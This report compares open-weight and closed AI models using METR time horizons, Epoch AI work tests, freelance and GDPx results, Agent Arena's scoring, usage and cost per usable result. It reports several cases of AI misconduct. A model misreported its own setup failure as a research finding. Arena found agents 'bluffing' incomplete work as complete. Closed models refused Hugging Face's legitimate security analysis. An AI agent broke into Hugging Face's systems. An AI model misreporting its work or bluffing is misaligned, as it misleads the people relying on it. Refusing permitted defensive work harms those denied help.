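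METR has published few results for open-weight models. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, according to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*. That was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older, and less than half of GPT-5's horizon. For an 80% chance of success, Kimi's horizon was 15 minutes.

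Kimi K2 Thinking is the last open-weight model in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026. METR's results therefore can't show whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 can complete tasks as long as their benchmark scores suggest. Open-weight models also take extra work to test, because METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and doesn't record METR's private tasks.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are also new to the task, so someone who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests.

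An open-weight model with a shorter horizon might still be good enough if users can afford several attempts. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* calculates that two independent runs of a Chinese model would usually match one run of a leading American model on METR's tasks. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

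A model's attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, a second run would raise the overall chance of at least one success from 50% to only about 58%, compared with 75% if the runs were independent.

### Office tasks and freelance jobs

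In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work. It gave them 11 tasks based on that work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got one attempt per task and about as much background information as a new employee would have (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a person who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who didn't check the setup could have published a false result.

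Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on high coding scores, but it is based on very few tasks, judged by one employer's standards.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though Fable and Astra led its own capabilities index.

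A small improvement can matter a lot if it makes a model's work good enough to use without corrections. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An even higher-scoring model adds little for simple charts, but producing a usable research plan may require a much better model than those available now.

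Freelance work shows a similarly large gap between test scores and finished jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

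Claude Fable 5 was only a few points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but it completed almost twice as many freelance projects. The order of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is less certain. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, there were 240 projects, which would put Claude Opus 4.8 only five ahead.

Chat votes are a poorer guide to difficult professional work. SemiAnalysis's GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. On Arena's text board that month, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Kan and colleagues suggest that popularity reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, and that few people give models problems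 hard enough to show their limits.

### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, Arena's ranking of agents, uses jobs that people bring to the site, such as analysing a company's accounts or repairing a broken program. Arena randomly assigns one model to each session, and the user works with it instead of voting between two answers. The site recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and planning at about 11% each.

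Random assignment prevents a bias that affects most records of real use. If people chose their own model, they might save their hardest jobs for the strongest one, which would make it fail more often. With random assignment, every model should get a similar mix of jobs and users.

At launch, Arena measured five signals:

- whether the user's final click on a task was approval or disapproval
- whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints
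- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it, which Arena calls steerability
- how many further commands the agent needed after one of its commands failed, with an extra penalty for giving up
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, which Arena calls tool hallucination

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with a baseline, usually the average across all the models with equal weight:

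effect of a model = its average result − the baseline

The headline figure, "net improvement", averages a model's effects on the separate signals. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate.

A model's net improvement therefore differs from the share of tasks it completes, and it can fall when other models get better. Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The baseline is 60%, so the best model's net improvement is +10 points. If a new model that succeeds on 80% replaces the weakest one, the baseline rises to 70%. The 70% model's net improvement then falls to zero, although it performs as well as before.

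### What could bias net improvement

The first three signals depend on what users think of the work, and so partly on their mood. Random assignment accounts for the moods users bring with them, since an irritable user is equally likely to get any model, but it can't correct for moods the model creates. Users may approve work from a friendly, confident agent that they would have asked a colder one to redo.

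Arena has found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click to approve the work. The other two signals don't depend on the user's opinion, but they measure how smoothly an agent works rather than whether the result is correct.

Missing feedback could also favour some models. If two models each do 60 jobs well and 40 badly, and half of the satisfied users click to approve, each model gets 30 approvals. If 20 of the first model's dissatisfied users click to disapprove, its success rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If only ten of the second model's do, and the rest leave without clicking, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Arena's launch description does not explain how Arena treats tasks on which nobody clicks.

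Arena can measure steerability only after a user has corrected the agent, which can lower the score of a strong model that needs correction only on hard tasks. Suppose a strong model at first fails ten hard tasks out of 100 and fixes five after correction, a rate of 50%. A weaker model fails the same ten and 30 easy ones, then fixes five of the hard tasks and 27 of the easy ones, a rate of 80%. The weaker model looks more steerable, even though it leaves eight tasks unfinished and the stronger one leaves five. Error recovery has the same problem, since an agent whose only errors are hard to fix will seem slow to recover.

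Averaging the signals also requires deciding how much each one matters. With equal weights, a model can make up for a drop in confirmed success with an equal improvement in avoiding tools that don't exist. An accountant who needs correct figures would probably give success much more weight.

Arena's users may differ from a company's staff. People are unlikely to upload confidential files to a public site, so some kinds of office work are probably rare on Arena.

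### Agent Arena from June to November

When Arena launched the ranking in June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 put the company third among developers. The table shows some of the results IT之家 published for the week to 22 November.

| Place | Model | Net improvement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.4% | Closed |
| 2nd | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | Closed |
| 3rd | Gemini 4 Neon | 18.3% | Closed |
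| 7th | GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.9% | Closed |
| 18th | Qwen4-Max | 7.3% | Unclear |
| 21st | Hy4 | 6.1% | Open-weight in its preview version |
| 24th | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.9% | Unclear |

Willison describes Tencent's Hy4 Preview as open-weight, though Arena lists it only as "Hy4". It is unclear whether people can download the versions of Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro that Arena tested. The 20-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen4-Max therefore doesn't reliably measure the gap between closed and open-weight models.

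The results from the two dates are also hard to compare. Third place among developers is easier to reach than third place among models, because one company can hold several of the top places in the model ranking. Newer models have since raised the baseline, and Arena changed its signals and definitions on 18 November. The November figures do show a clear lead for Claude Fable 5.2, with a margin of error of three points. Qwen4-Max, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all had positive scores, so they did better than average if the baseline was still the average model.

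### Usage and spending

Usage is some evidence of a model's usefulness, because people who pay for a model have a reason to notice whether it works. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Open-weight models clearly have many serious users, but the OpenAI figure is months older and leaves out ChatGPT use.

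Counting tokens also overstates the usage of wordy models. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model in Artificial Analysis's tests, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). If two models finish the same job and one writes four times as many tokens, it will appear to have four times the usage.

In the OpenRouter data that Nagle and Yue studied, closed models had about 80% of usage and cost about eight times as much per token as open ones, so they received about 97% of the spending. Customers evidently thought the closed models were worth paying for, but a high price raises a model's share of spending even if the model is no better.

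Customers also choose models for reasons other than the quality of their answers:

- Price can decide the matter when several models are good enough.
- Privacy rules may require a company to keep its data on its own computers, which rules out most closed models.
- Speed matters in a live conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests and took more than four minutes to begin its answer.
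- A good product can make up for a weaker model, and SemiAnalysis's staff partly credited Anthropic's products for their preference for Claude Fable 5.

A customer's explanation for choosing a model may not separate capability from speed. Understanding AI reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the company 8090 had moved much of its work to Kimi K2 on Groq because it was "way more performant" and much cheaper than OpenAI and Anthropic. Groq is a host known for speed, so "performant" may refer to response speed.

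### When a lower rank costs the user nothing

For many jobs, several models are good enough, and a higher-ranked one only costs more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but expects it to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday ones. This is one experienced user's opinion, but some test results for open-weight models show the same pattern.

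On the Ruby on Rails coding test, Kimi K3 did as well as Claude Fable 5. IT之家 lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 would therefore be cheaper for this work unless it used more than about 3.3 times as many tokens. Buyers need to check token use, since Arena has found that some models with lower list prices cost more per session, either because they take more steps or because users need more turns to get what they want.

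Some open-weight models are far cheaper still. In late November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one point behind Kimi K3 on Arena's frontend leaderboard. It cost 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, one-twentieth and one-twenty-fifth of Kimi K3's prices. A studio that compared the two only on voters' preferences would have had little reason to pay more for Kimi K3.

A lower-ranked model can do work that higher-ranked models refuse. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) describes a case from that month, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's security staff first asked closed models to help examine the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and worked through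 more than 17,000 recorded events without sending the data elsewhere. No ranking of answer quality would have predicted this result, although CloudRift works on software for running open-weight models and so has a reason to emphasise their advantages.

Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on how often it fails and how much it costs to find out. If users can retry until an attempt succeeds, the average cost of a usable result is:

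(price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose an open-weight model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a closed model charges $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If software checks the result for free, a usable result costs about $1.67 from the open-weight model and $12.50 from the closed one. If a person has to spend $60 worth of time checking each attempt, a usable result costs about $102 from the open-weight model and $88 from the closed one. The two models cost the same per usable result when checking each attempt costs $26.

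This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the checker catches every failure. In METR's results, some models fail certain tasks every time, so retrying those tasks only adds cost. An undetected failure can cost far more than using either model, for example if a hotel's website sells the same room twice.

On very hard work, a low price may not help. Kan and colleagues looked for models that no rival could beat on both cost and performance on GDPx. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only just qualified, at the cheapest and weakest end, and all the others that qualified came from OpenAI. But they also noted that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and GDPx deliberately leaves out fields where the strongest models would add less. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster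 than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so a buyer who compared costs in July should compare them again before signing a contract in December.
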